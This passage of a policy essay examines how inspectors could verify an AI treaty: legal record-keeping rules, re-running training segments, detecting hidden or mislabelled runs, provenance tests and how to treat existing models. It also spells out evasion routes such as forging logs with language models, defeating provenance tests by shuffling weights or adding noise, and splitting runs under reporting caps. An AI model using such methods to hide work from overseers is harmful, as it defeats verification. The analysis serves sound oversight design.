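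California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model. They may black out trade secrets and security information but must keep the full text for at least five years, according to Glassman's *California's SB 53*. A more useful provision for a baseline requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Plural Policy. The state could therefore have a record of a model that was never released to the public. However, the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so foreign inspectors would need the state's help to see them.

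New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The National Law Review says the original version required developers to keep their full safety protocols for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version requires large developers to file disclosure statements every two years and lets the regulator consider further reporting duties. Legislators had earlier dropped a requirement for third-party auditors.

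Keeping records for five or ten years would be long enough, because AI computing has grown so quickly that nearly all of it has happened in the last five years. But these rules cover descriptions of models and safety plans, not the files inspectors would need to repeat the training. None of them requires a developer to keep its job logs, its intermediate checkpoints or a record of the order in which it fed data to the model, so a firm could follow them all and still delete every checkpoint except the last.

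Governments are also still building the capacity to check what developers tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving public bodies the power to verify it, and says the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

### Re-running part of a training run

Training is a long series of small steps. At each step, the program gives the model a batch of data, calculates the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest), and moves the weights a little the other way:

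new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step depends only on the current weights, the optimiser's state, the batch and settings such as the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change. Anyone who has all of these can start from a checkpoint in the middle of a run and repeat the steps that followed.

An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer hands over its code, settings, checkpoints and data, with the data in the order it used them.
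2. The inspectors pick some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. For each segment they load the first checkpoint and repeat the training on the same data.
4. They compare the weights they get with the developer's next checkpoint.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out in applying the method to rules on large-scale training. Re-running a sample of segments takes much less. If a fraction *s* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* segments chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, a formula that Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) use in *SciCheck*. If a tenth of the segments are false, re-running 20 gives an 88% chance and re-running 45 gives 99%.

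The idea of checking a sample of the transitions between checkpoints goes back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed it, partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. They trained two image-recognition models for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures, then tried to reproduce the results. They measured the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models.

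When Jia and colleagues repeated training one step at a time from saved weights, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the smaller model's entire run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was about 0.96, so the second model was almost as far from the first as an unrelated one would have been. Small discrepancies build up during a run, so inspectors have to repeat training in short segments. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, which Jia and colleagues call common practice, kept the error well below 1.

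Choi and colleagues tackle a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. It means showing which data produced a given set of weights. Their least compute-intensive test uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. Inspectors run each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer says came immediately before it, and look for that temporary improvement. Choi and colleagues found it in a small version of GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, whose makers had also released the exact order of the data. With a 1% sample, the tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Inspectors can re-run any segment of the training that looks suspicious.

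The tests have limits for old models. To rule out a second dataset that could explain the same weights, the developer has to derive the starting weights and the data order from a code calculated from the dataset. It must do this before training begins, so inspectors cannot add this protection to a finished run. The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will generate, and it can miss small additions of data. Nguyen and colleagues report that researchers have forged training records that passed proof-of-learning checks. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulated training passed both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one test each.

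Widely spaced checkpoints also make training records harder to check. The invented firm saved forty checkpoints during a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so each segment contains 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 146 days to re-run one segment. If the firm had saved 4,000 checkpoints, a segment would take them 35 hours. Choi and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask the developer to repeat a long segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and then check a small part of the new record. A firm with 100,000 H100s could repeat the segment in about a day and a half. Over such a long segment, however, the repeated run might drift too far from the original for the checkpoints at the end of the segment to match.

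### Why the weights do not match exactly

The drift comes mostly from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the answer. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type and number of chips and the timing of the run.

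Inspectors can accept small differences between re-run and declared training, or remove them. If they accept them, they have to decide how large a difference can arise without cheating. Su and colleagues do this by measuring how far gradients differ when honest parties repeat the same training on different hardware. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the re-run weights are from the declared ones, and also train a reference model to see what normal training looks like.

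A developer can remove the differences by making every chip add numbers in a fixed order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model this way and published its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that volunteers can each check a few steps on ordinary computers. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, use a faster method that lets the chip add numbers in any order where rounding provably will not occur, and uses slower exact arithmetic elsewhere.

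| Work | What it tested | Match | Added cost | Honest work wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning of language and image models on ten GPUs | Approximate | 14% more computing | Under 0.5%, or up to 1.1% when conditions changed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,700 runs of three networks with 100,000–500,000 parameters | Approximate | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of one retraining | 0–4.4% |
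| Donaghy and colleagues | A 1.6-billion-parameter model, 400 billion tokens | Exact | Training 5.2–6.8 times slower | None expected |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and Nvidia chips | Exact | 12–61% longer per step in the larger tests | None expected |

Even a low error rate can produce false alarms when inspectors check many segments. At 0.5%, checking 200 honest segments would produce one false alarm on average. A treaty would therefore need a way to investigate a failed check before anyone treated it as cheating.

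The approximate methods did well in these tests. All of Su and colleagues' attacks failed. Nguyen and colleagues' method scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cheats and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But a trillion-parameter model has about two million times as many parameters as the largest network they tested. Su and colleagues tested larger models, but only on fine-tuning, and assumed that the inspectors already knew the starting model.

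The time needed for exact matching has fallen from several times the original training time to well under twice in the best recent work, though the two sets of figures have different baselines. This helps with future models, but a developer that trained a model in 2024 without such methods cannot go back and make the run repeatable on other hardware.

Some old runs may still be exactly repeatable. *DASH* (2026) describes such repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. To repeat a run, inspectors would need the same type of chip, the same software and the same arrangement of work across chips. A firm that had scrapped its old cluster might be unable to repeat its own run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) handles differences between chips by storing a record of rounding decisions,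 but again the developer has to make this record during training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says proof-of-learning and proof-of-training still need research before a treaty could use them. Confidentiality is also a problem, because inspectors need the weights, code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests re-running the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, but admits that this is "a tall order".

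### A run that is missing from the files

All these methods check training runs that the developer has declared. If the files pass, inspectors can be fairly confident that the training took place as described. If the developer left out a run, inspectors have no checkpoint to load and no segment to re-run. Re-running therefore tests whether a declaration is correct, not whether it is complete, and a firm could pass every check while hiding a second model.

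Nguyen and colleagues' own system has this gap by design. Scientists can experiment freely and need to record a run only when they want it verified. That is sensible for checking published research, but treaty inspectors would be just as concerned about the runs nobody submitted.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to connect the two problems, in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did and inspectors would test samples of it, partly by re-running the work. If the verified entries accounted for nearly all the chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state and say most of the mechanisms they cover need years of research, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But inspectors who visit a data centre today cannot see what it was doing two years ago,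 so they would have to rely on the job logs as the register.

Re-running can also limit how much computing a firm could hide by overstating what its declared models used. Inspectors can re-run a segment, count the operations in each step, and multiply by the number of steps to get the true total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds a similar benefit for power measurements. If a verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware, the upper limit on hidden computing would fall by about 70%, from 1.16 to 0.34 on the paper's scale. According to the paper, no verifier can do this today.

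Inspectors could also sample the job log. In the earlier example, the firm with 100,000 chips declared 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations of experiments. Suppose 10²⁶ of those operations were actually used to train an undeclared model. If the inspectors picked moments of chip time at random and examined whatever job was running, each pick would have about a 16% chance of landing on the hidden run. Twenty picks would have a 97% chance of finding it. If the training had taken only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty picks would have a 42% chance of finding it, and a hundred would have a 94% chance.

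This seems a more promising use of old records than trying to balance the totals, because it can work even when nobody knows utilisation precisely. But the inspectors must recognise an undeclared model when they come across one, which they might not if the firm kept only a job name. It also fails if the firm deleted the job from the log.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record that the operator could not edit. Inspectors would capture and timestamp the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and store a short code for it. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those codes. This could expose undeclared work in a known data centre, but not in a hidden one, and it would not cover work done before the equipment arrived.

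### Could independent records expose a gap?

South Africa's records were hard to falsify partly because they had to agree with one another, and AI records could work similarly. Suppose a firm used all 100,000 chips for five days to train a model it later left off its declaration, then deleted the job from its log. The log would show the cluster idle for those five days, but the utility's meter readings might contradict it. If the scheduler numbered its jobs in order, one number would also be missing.

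Other traces would be scattered around the company. An engineer may have sent a message complaining about a crash on the third night of training. A spreadsheet of test results might have a column for a model that is not on the declaration, or a program might try to load a file that no longer exists. The firm could find and remove most of these traces, but someone would have to remember them all, and the utility would still have its own electricity readings.

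However, the log would still match the bills if the firm kept the job in the log but called it an experiment. Cross-checks between records are therefore good at finding deleted jobs but poor at spotting mislabelled ones. To catch a false label, inspectors would have to look at what the job produced, such as its loss curve, its checkpoints or the tests staff ran on it afterwards.

Honest firms will also have gaps in their records, since messages may auto-delete after a few months and engineers may wipe old logs to free up space. As with Iraq's bombs, inspectors would have to avoid treating every missing record as a sign of an undeclared model. But if only one week's logs were missing from a firm's busiest month, inspectors would have good reason to ask about that week.

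### Can inspectors still recognise a genuine record?

Rich's argument for trusting the Y Plant's logbooks, that nobody could fake the clerks' habits, would be much weaker today. A language model that has read an engineer's old messages can write new ones with the same abbreviations and spelling mistakes. It can also write the replies and the incident report, and a short program can generate logs with matching times. One person might now do in a few days what would once have taken a team of forgers months.

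A firm would not need to invent much to hide a training run. It could delete the messages about the run and replace them with ordinary discussion of a failed experiment. An inspector would probably notice nothing odd about the style.

An inspector should give little weight to a training record, such as a loss curve, just because it looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues made false records by replaying statistics from genuine runs, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell these from records of honest training. Only re-running segments of the training exposed the false records.

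Digital files have no equivalent of ink dating, since a computer stamps a file with whatever date its clock shows. Some records are harder to alter than others. Programmers commonly keep their code in a system where each saved version includes a hash, a string calculated from the version before, so changing an old version changes the hashes of all the later ones. A firm can rewrite the entire chain, but it would no longer match any old copy on a former employee's laptop. *AIBoMGen* (2026) extends the idea to training by signing and hashing the data, settings and finished model as the system produces them. It is an early prototype, limited to simple models of images and tables. A signature also shows only that nobody has changed the file since signing it, and the contents may have been false from the start.

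The best remaining test is to compare the firm's files with copies that it could not have edited. If a cloud provider's backup from 2025 contains the same job log that the firm presents in 2027, the firm did not invent that log after the treaty talks began. Inspectors would learn more from a few such matches than from a large archive that only the firm had held.

AI could help the inspectors as well. A large AI developer may have millions of jobs and messages, too many to cross-check by hand, but software could search them for model names missing from the declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine sensitive material and reveal only the answer to an agreed question, though they say this depends on how the technology develops. They also list threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification, so it is hard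 to say which side would gain more.

### What staff could add

Records are often useless without the people who made them. Rich needed the Y Plant's operators to explain its losses, and an inspector looking at a job called "run-4471-b-retry" would need an engineer to identify it. Staff could also say why a run stopped early, who used the resulting model and where it was stored. They might mention a project that had left no clear trace in the files.

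Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, because they have strong precedent and can cover almost any kind of claim. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about interviews, because the value of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie. Inconsistent answers may reveal that someone is lying. Better lie detectors might also help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

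Inspectors can make lying harder by interviewing people separately about details that a cover story might not include. A text generator can write a consistent set of fake messages, but it cannot give a dozen people matching memories of events that did not happen. An engineer who says a five-day job was a failed experiment should be able to say what failed, who noticed and what the team tried next. Colleagues should remember roughly the same events, though it may also be a warning sign if they all give the same polished answer.

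Staff may have good reasons to keep quiet. South Africa's nuclear workers had signed secrecy agreements, and AI employees may worry about breaking similar agreements, losing their shares in the company or being prosecuted. SB 53 requires large developers to protect employees who make certain disclosures, according to Glassman, but a promise of protection is less reliable if the employee's own government is running the hidden project. Baker and colleagues list protecting whistleblowers from state suppression among the problems a verification scheme would have to solve.

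Former employees are probably the most useful people to interview. They no longer depend on the firm for their salary, and some will have moved abroad or to a competitor. They could also tell inspectors which records used to exist, which would help to show whether a missing file was removed or never made. But a firm would try hardest to keep the people who had worked on a secret model.

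## What would even a perfect training history miss?

If the logs, re-runs and interviews all worked and inspectors learned of every training run ever carried out, they would have a complete list of the models developers had made. They still would not know who held each model or how many copies there were.

### Making uranium and copying files

The production history was useful in South Africa because it limited how much the government could be hiding:

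uranium held = produced + acquired − used − transferred − lost

Albright estimated that the Y Plant made about 990 kilograms of HEU in total. If that is right, South Africa could not have hidden more domestically made HEU than that, and each kilogram inspectors weighed reduced the amount that could still be hidden. South Africa might have acquired some HEU abroad, but that would have left the supplier with less, and the supplier's accounts might have revealed the gap.

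Model weights have no such equation, because copying them uses nothing up. Finding a hundred copies doesn't reduce the number that might still be hidden. A supplier that gives away a copy keeps its own, so nothing is missing from its accounts.

A hidden copy of a model takes up very little space. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte. Kimi K2, a model of about that size from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up 1.03 terabytes, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. A later version, K2 Thinking, takes up only 594 gigabytes, which he thinks is because Moonshot stored the weights at four bits (half a byte) each. At a gigabyte per second, somebody could copy the original K2 files onto a pocket-sized drive in about 17 minutes.

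### Models that a party did not train

A party can obtain a model in at least six ways other than training it from scratch. Most of them leave no trace in the party's own training records.

| Route | In the party's own training records | Where inspectors might find a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Nothing | The victim's security logs, if it noticed |
| Purchase | Nothing | Contracts, payments, the seller's staff |
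| Transfer from an ally | Nothing | The ally's files, if inspectors may see them |
| Download of open weights | Nothing | Logs of the site that hosts the files |
| Rented foreign computing | Possibly nothing at home | The data centre owner's rental records |
| Training on another model's outputs | A training run, perhaps a small one | The other developer's customer logs |

Governments that steal weights or quietly share them have no reason to announce it, so there is little public evidence about the first three routes. A leak from the French firm Mistral shows the problem on a small scale. Copies of its model Miqu-70B began circulating online in 2024, though Mistral had not published it. An inspector could learn from Mistral's training records how it made the model, but not who had downloaded it.

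Purchases can be open and legitimate. Cloud companies already run models that other firms trained, and store the weights on their own machines. A transfer between allies would be harder to trace. South Africa refused to name its uranium suppliers, and a party to an AI treaty might protect an ally in the same way. If the ally had not joined the treaty, inspectors would have no right to see its files.

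A firm can rent computing in another country, train a model there, and send the weights home over the internet. A compute balance for the firm's own country would miss that training run. A perfect worldwide history would include it, but the customer named on the rental contract might be a shell company.

### Downloading a model near the frontier

Anyone can legally download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 for others to run on their own machines (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far such models trail the best publicly available proprietary ones. On the day its weights were published, K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 64 days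 earlier. A government with no AI laboratory could therefore have acquired, in an afternoon, a model about two months behind the public frontier.

Because K3.1 Pro's weights are public, inspectors could sensibly assume that every party has a copy and not look for it, but they would still want to know what each party had done with its copy. K3.1 Pro shows how much further training can add. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot made it from its earlier K3 by using reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and changing some of the model's layers. On Agent Arena, which rates models from real users' sessions, K3 had scored 0.9% above the average model, and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above it. K3's weights were public too, so another firm could have started from them and kept the result to itself.

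### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) stressed that it is "not inherently nefarious". Google distils its larger Gemini models to make its cheaper Flash models, and academics often distil commercial models for research.

American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Lawfare reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek, and that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's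 science adviser, said this let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Three US security agencies went further on 8 September, naming six Chinese firms that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". These accusations come from the firms' competitors and a rival government. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts on its own service, but it can't see how much they helped improve another company's model.

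Distillation leaves a training run in the party's own records, so a perfect history would include it. But the record would understate what the model can do, because part of its ability came from somebody else's much larger run. The larger model's outputs may also be a small part of the training data. Donaghy and colleagues used 400 billion tokens to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters, whereas the agencies spoke of "billions" from American models. If a treaty required parties to declare only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it might cover the original model and miss a distilled one that had learned much of the original's skill.

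The routes can also combine. Moonshot is one of the six firms in the September advisory, and it published K3.1 Pro two months later. If the accusation is right and that model benefited, anyone who downloads it gets some of what the American developers paid for, without contacting them.

### Has the party really deleted it?

A party might admit it once held a model but say it has deleted every copy. Inspectors can check part of this claim. Deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, so the data stays on the drive until new data overwrites it. Inspectors could fill a drive to capacity with random numbers of their own and read them back. If every number came back correctly, the drive would have almost no room for anything else. Inspectors could also watch the party shred its drives.

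But both checks cover only the drives that the party presents. A cloud company or a contractor might still have a backup. Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses and could not prove it afterwards. Witnesses would help less with models, because inspectors who see a bomb destroyed know that it is gone, while inspectors who see a model deleted know only that one copy is gone. Even an honest party could not be sure that it had deleted every copy, since a former employee might have taken one.

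Old network logs would seldom settle the matter. Sending a terabyte out of a data centre over a month takes about three megabits a second, roughly as much as one person streaming a film. That would be hard to notice in the traffic of a data centre that serves millions of customers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely, because it is hard to track every copy of a model once it is in use. This would also make deletion much easier to verify, since inspectors would only have to check the machines inside. But the security has to be in place before anyone can take a copy out. For a model that already exists, inspectors would have to establish that no copy had ever left, and they have no way to do that.

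### Is one model descended from another?

Suppose inspectors find an unlisted model on a server, and the party says it is an ordinary fine-tuned version of a public model. Researchers have developed several tests that could help check that claim.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that requires only the ability to put questions to both models. It works as follows:

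1. The tester picks short random pieces of text whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model would continue with "be".
2. The tester gives the same pieces to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated "control" models, and notes the first token that each one produces.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent and with each control.
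4. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

In an invented example, the suspect model gives the same token as the possible parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 38%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. With only 100 prompts, the same gap would be about one standard error, which is very weak evidence.

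Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. However, the largest model had four billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has about 700 times as many. The test also needs good controls. With only four random controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct. In that set, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, so inspectors testing a collection of mostly unrelated models should expect a larger share of false matches.

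A party could also disguise a model by adding noise to its answers. Nikolić and colleagues say this could weaken the test, and they left countermeasures for later work.

Inspectors can do much better if they have the weights of both models. A model's weights are random before training, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models had separate random starts. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Their order is arbitrary, so two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance.

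The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the paired units sit at the same positions throughout the layer, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues applied this to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, each with a probability of coincidence too small for the computer to represent. It still worked on a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that the leaked Miqu-70B descended from Meta's Llama 2.

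A cheat could defeat this version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, which compares two sets of weights that the cheat would probably have to shuffle together to keep the model working. It does not give exact probabilities, but it separated related pairs of models from unrelated ones, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare models with different designs.

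When Zhu and colleagues compared models' predictions directly, a known descendant of Llama 2 differed from it more than some independently trained models did, which is a reason for caution about tests that use only a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues' controls reduce this problem, though their test still misses 10–20% of derived models. Developers may let inspectors prompt a model long before they agree to hand over its weights, so inspectors may have to start with these weaker tests.

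The weights test instead misses distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the model it learned from, because its training started from its own random weights. A firm that had distilled a rival's model could therefore pass the test without cheating.

Two other methods could let inspectors test more cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles models with more than one parent by producing a shortlist of likely ancestors, and the tester can set the chance of leaving out a true one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can test a piece of text as well as a model. It uses the order in which the original model saw its training data, so it needs records that many developers are reluctant to disclose. It also needs either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models,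 both of which are expensive.

Inspectors need a suspect model before they can use any of these tests. They cannot prompt a file of weights kept in a safe, or compare it with anything, until they have found it. Testing text comes closest to a search method, because inspectors could examine what an anonymous online service produces. But if a party used its hidden model only in private, inspectors would have no text to test.

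The tests become much more useful once inspectors have found an unlisted model. A match with a declared model would suggest an undeclared derivative or copy. If the model matched neither a declared model nor a public one, the party might have left a base model off its list or acquired one from someone else.

### Does a hidden copy matter if nobody runs it?

A sceptic could reply that weights on a drive do nothing until somebody runs them, and running a large model takes chips, which inspectors can count. Even a developer can run its model only on the chips it has. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing K3's weights could benefit Moonshot by letting the model spread far beyond the company's own computing infrastructure. At 16 bits per parameter, K3 needs more than 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, according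 to a calculation in 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

The reply is right about uses that need a model to do an enormous amount of work. A party that wanted to serve millions of customers, or run many thousands of copies as researchers, would need large data centres, and a treaty could control which models may run there.

Many other uses need far fewer chips. At four bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to 问舟. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold it, with about 500 gigabytes to spare. The model uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. At 5% utilisation:

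24 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.05 ÷ (2.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5,700 tokens a second

That is nearly 500 million tokens a day from chips that draw about 17 kilowatts. Three servers are far below the scale that Baker and colleagues cover. They chose that scale so that verifiers would not intrude on smaller activities.

With 500 million tokens a day, a party could search for weaknesses in a rival's software, where one good discovery might be enough. In three weeks it could also generate about ten billion tokens for training another model, an amount that might be comparable to what the US agencies accuse the six Chinese firms of extracting. The party could then declare the new model and put the original back in the safe.

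Even a laptop can run a very large model, though slowly. Willison relays a report that somebody ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a MacBook Pro with 96 gigabytes of memory by loading from disk only the parts the model needs for each token. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, or about 16 gigabytes at four bits each. If the laptop had to read all 16 gigabytes from disk for every token, at five gigabytes a second, a 500-token answer would take nearly half an hour. That is too slow for most purposes, but it would be enough to check that a stolen file works.

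A party might also keep a copy in reserve in case it later left the treaty. It could then run the copy on the chips in its declared data centres, and loading the weights would take hours at most. By contrast, a country that left a nuclear treaty with a hidden stock of HEU would still have to build its bombs.

The value of a hidden copy depends on what everyone else has. The open-weight releases that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind the public frontier when they came out. If that gap persisted, a party that hid one of today's best public models would have little advantage after six months, because anyone could download a model as good. Unreleased models may be further ahead, as Raschka notes. But a treaty that slowed new training would also slow the open-weight models that were catching up, so a model hidden on the day the treaty took effect could keep its advantage for years.

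## How could a treaty treat models that already exist?

Leaving a model off an initial declaration is a violation only if the treaty required the party to declare it. Negotiators could avoid many verification problems by requiring less, for example by regulating only models that developers train in future. But how a treaty treats older models also affects whether a party gains or loses by being honest about them.

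Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a rule from some or all of it. It usually depends on a cut-off date, which decides whether something counts as existing or new. Older treaties and one recent law suggest five options for existing AI models.

| Option | Legal example | Models the initial declaration must list | Status of a model left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for future training only | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | None | Legal |
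| Exemption for every model made before a cut-off date | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None, but owners may have to prove a model's age | Legal if old enough |
| Exemption for declared models only | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Every model a party wants to keep | Illegal |
| Transition period | EU AI Act (2024) | None at first | Legal until the deadline |
| Retirement of models above a limit | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Every model above the limit, with all its copies | Illegal |

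### Rules for future training only

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Neither had to list or give up the larger bombs it already had. The United States kept the B53, a bomb of about nine megatons (sixty times the limit), and didn't dismantle the last one until 2011.

Daley's (2026) *Proving the Negative*, in the magazine War on the Rocks, analyses a similar rule for AI. In his example, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow such runs only under monitoring, so that each side has warning of what the other is about to build. Neither side would have to declare the models it had when the agreement began.

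Daley opens with a precedent for a treaty that leaves out what is hardest to verify. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed such inspections. An AI treaty that covered only future training would leave out existing models in much the same way.

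Daley also argues that if monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the detection provides information but no warning. Every model that exists when a treaty takes effect is already at that stage. A list of existing models would therefore come too late to give the warning Daley wants, although each side would still want to know what the other could do. He acknowledges another gap in his example: a model can gain new abilities without further training if its owner lets it reason for longer. An old model could therefore become more dangerous after the treaty began without anyone having to declare anything.

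Recent proposals for national laws also focus mainly on the future. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for American legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use. Under the fifth principle, companies could not train or deploy models past set capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

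None of the five, as Stanton and Parekh describe them, requires a company to list the models it already holds. The closest is a requirement to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access". Amodei had proposed such evaluators in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and wanted them to help assess completed models as well as the training process. An evaluator with this access might well learn about an old unreleased model, depending on which projects the company let its own employees see.

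### What the MIRI draft requires

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using existing models, including some that exceed the limit. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 were above 10²⁵.

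None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a party to declare existing models. The initial declaration required by Article V covers only chips. Within 120 days, each party must register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the AI chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Article IV requires parties to report training runs above 10²² operations before they start. Article XIII lets the treaty's technical body test models, but only those that come from declared training within the limits. An earlier version of the text, published as *Article IV* and *Article XIII*, does not address existing models either.

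An old model could still be discovered in two ways. If its owner wanted to train it further with more than 10²² operations, inspectors would see the code and data, and could ask for checkpoints. If its owner ran it in a monitored data centre, the operator might have to declare that work under Article VII. Neither route would reveal a model that was only stored on a drive, or one that ran on a cluster too small to register. DeepSeek-R1 could run on such a cluster, since it takes up a little under 700 gigabytes and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

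The draft agreement limits how far anyone can improve an old model. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training", and bans post-training runs above 10²³ operations. That limit is 2.5% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues explain that a treaty cannot stop people from using the many large models whose weights have been openly released, but it can stop large modifications.

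This cap applies to each run separately, which may leave a loophole. Runs below 10²² operations need no report or approval, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about a week. A party could train an old model in twelve successive runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations, exceeding 10²³ in total after eleven weeks without ever using a registered cluster. Inspectors would have to discover the runs before they could argue that the twelve should count as one.

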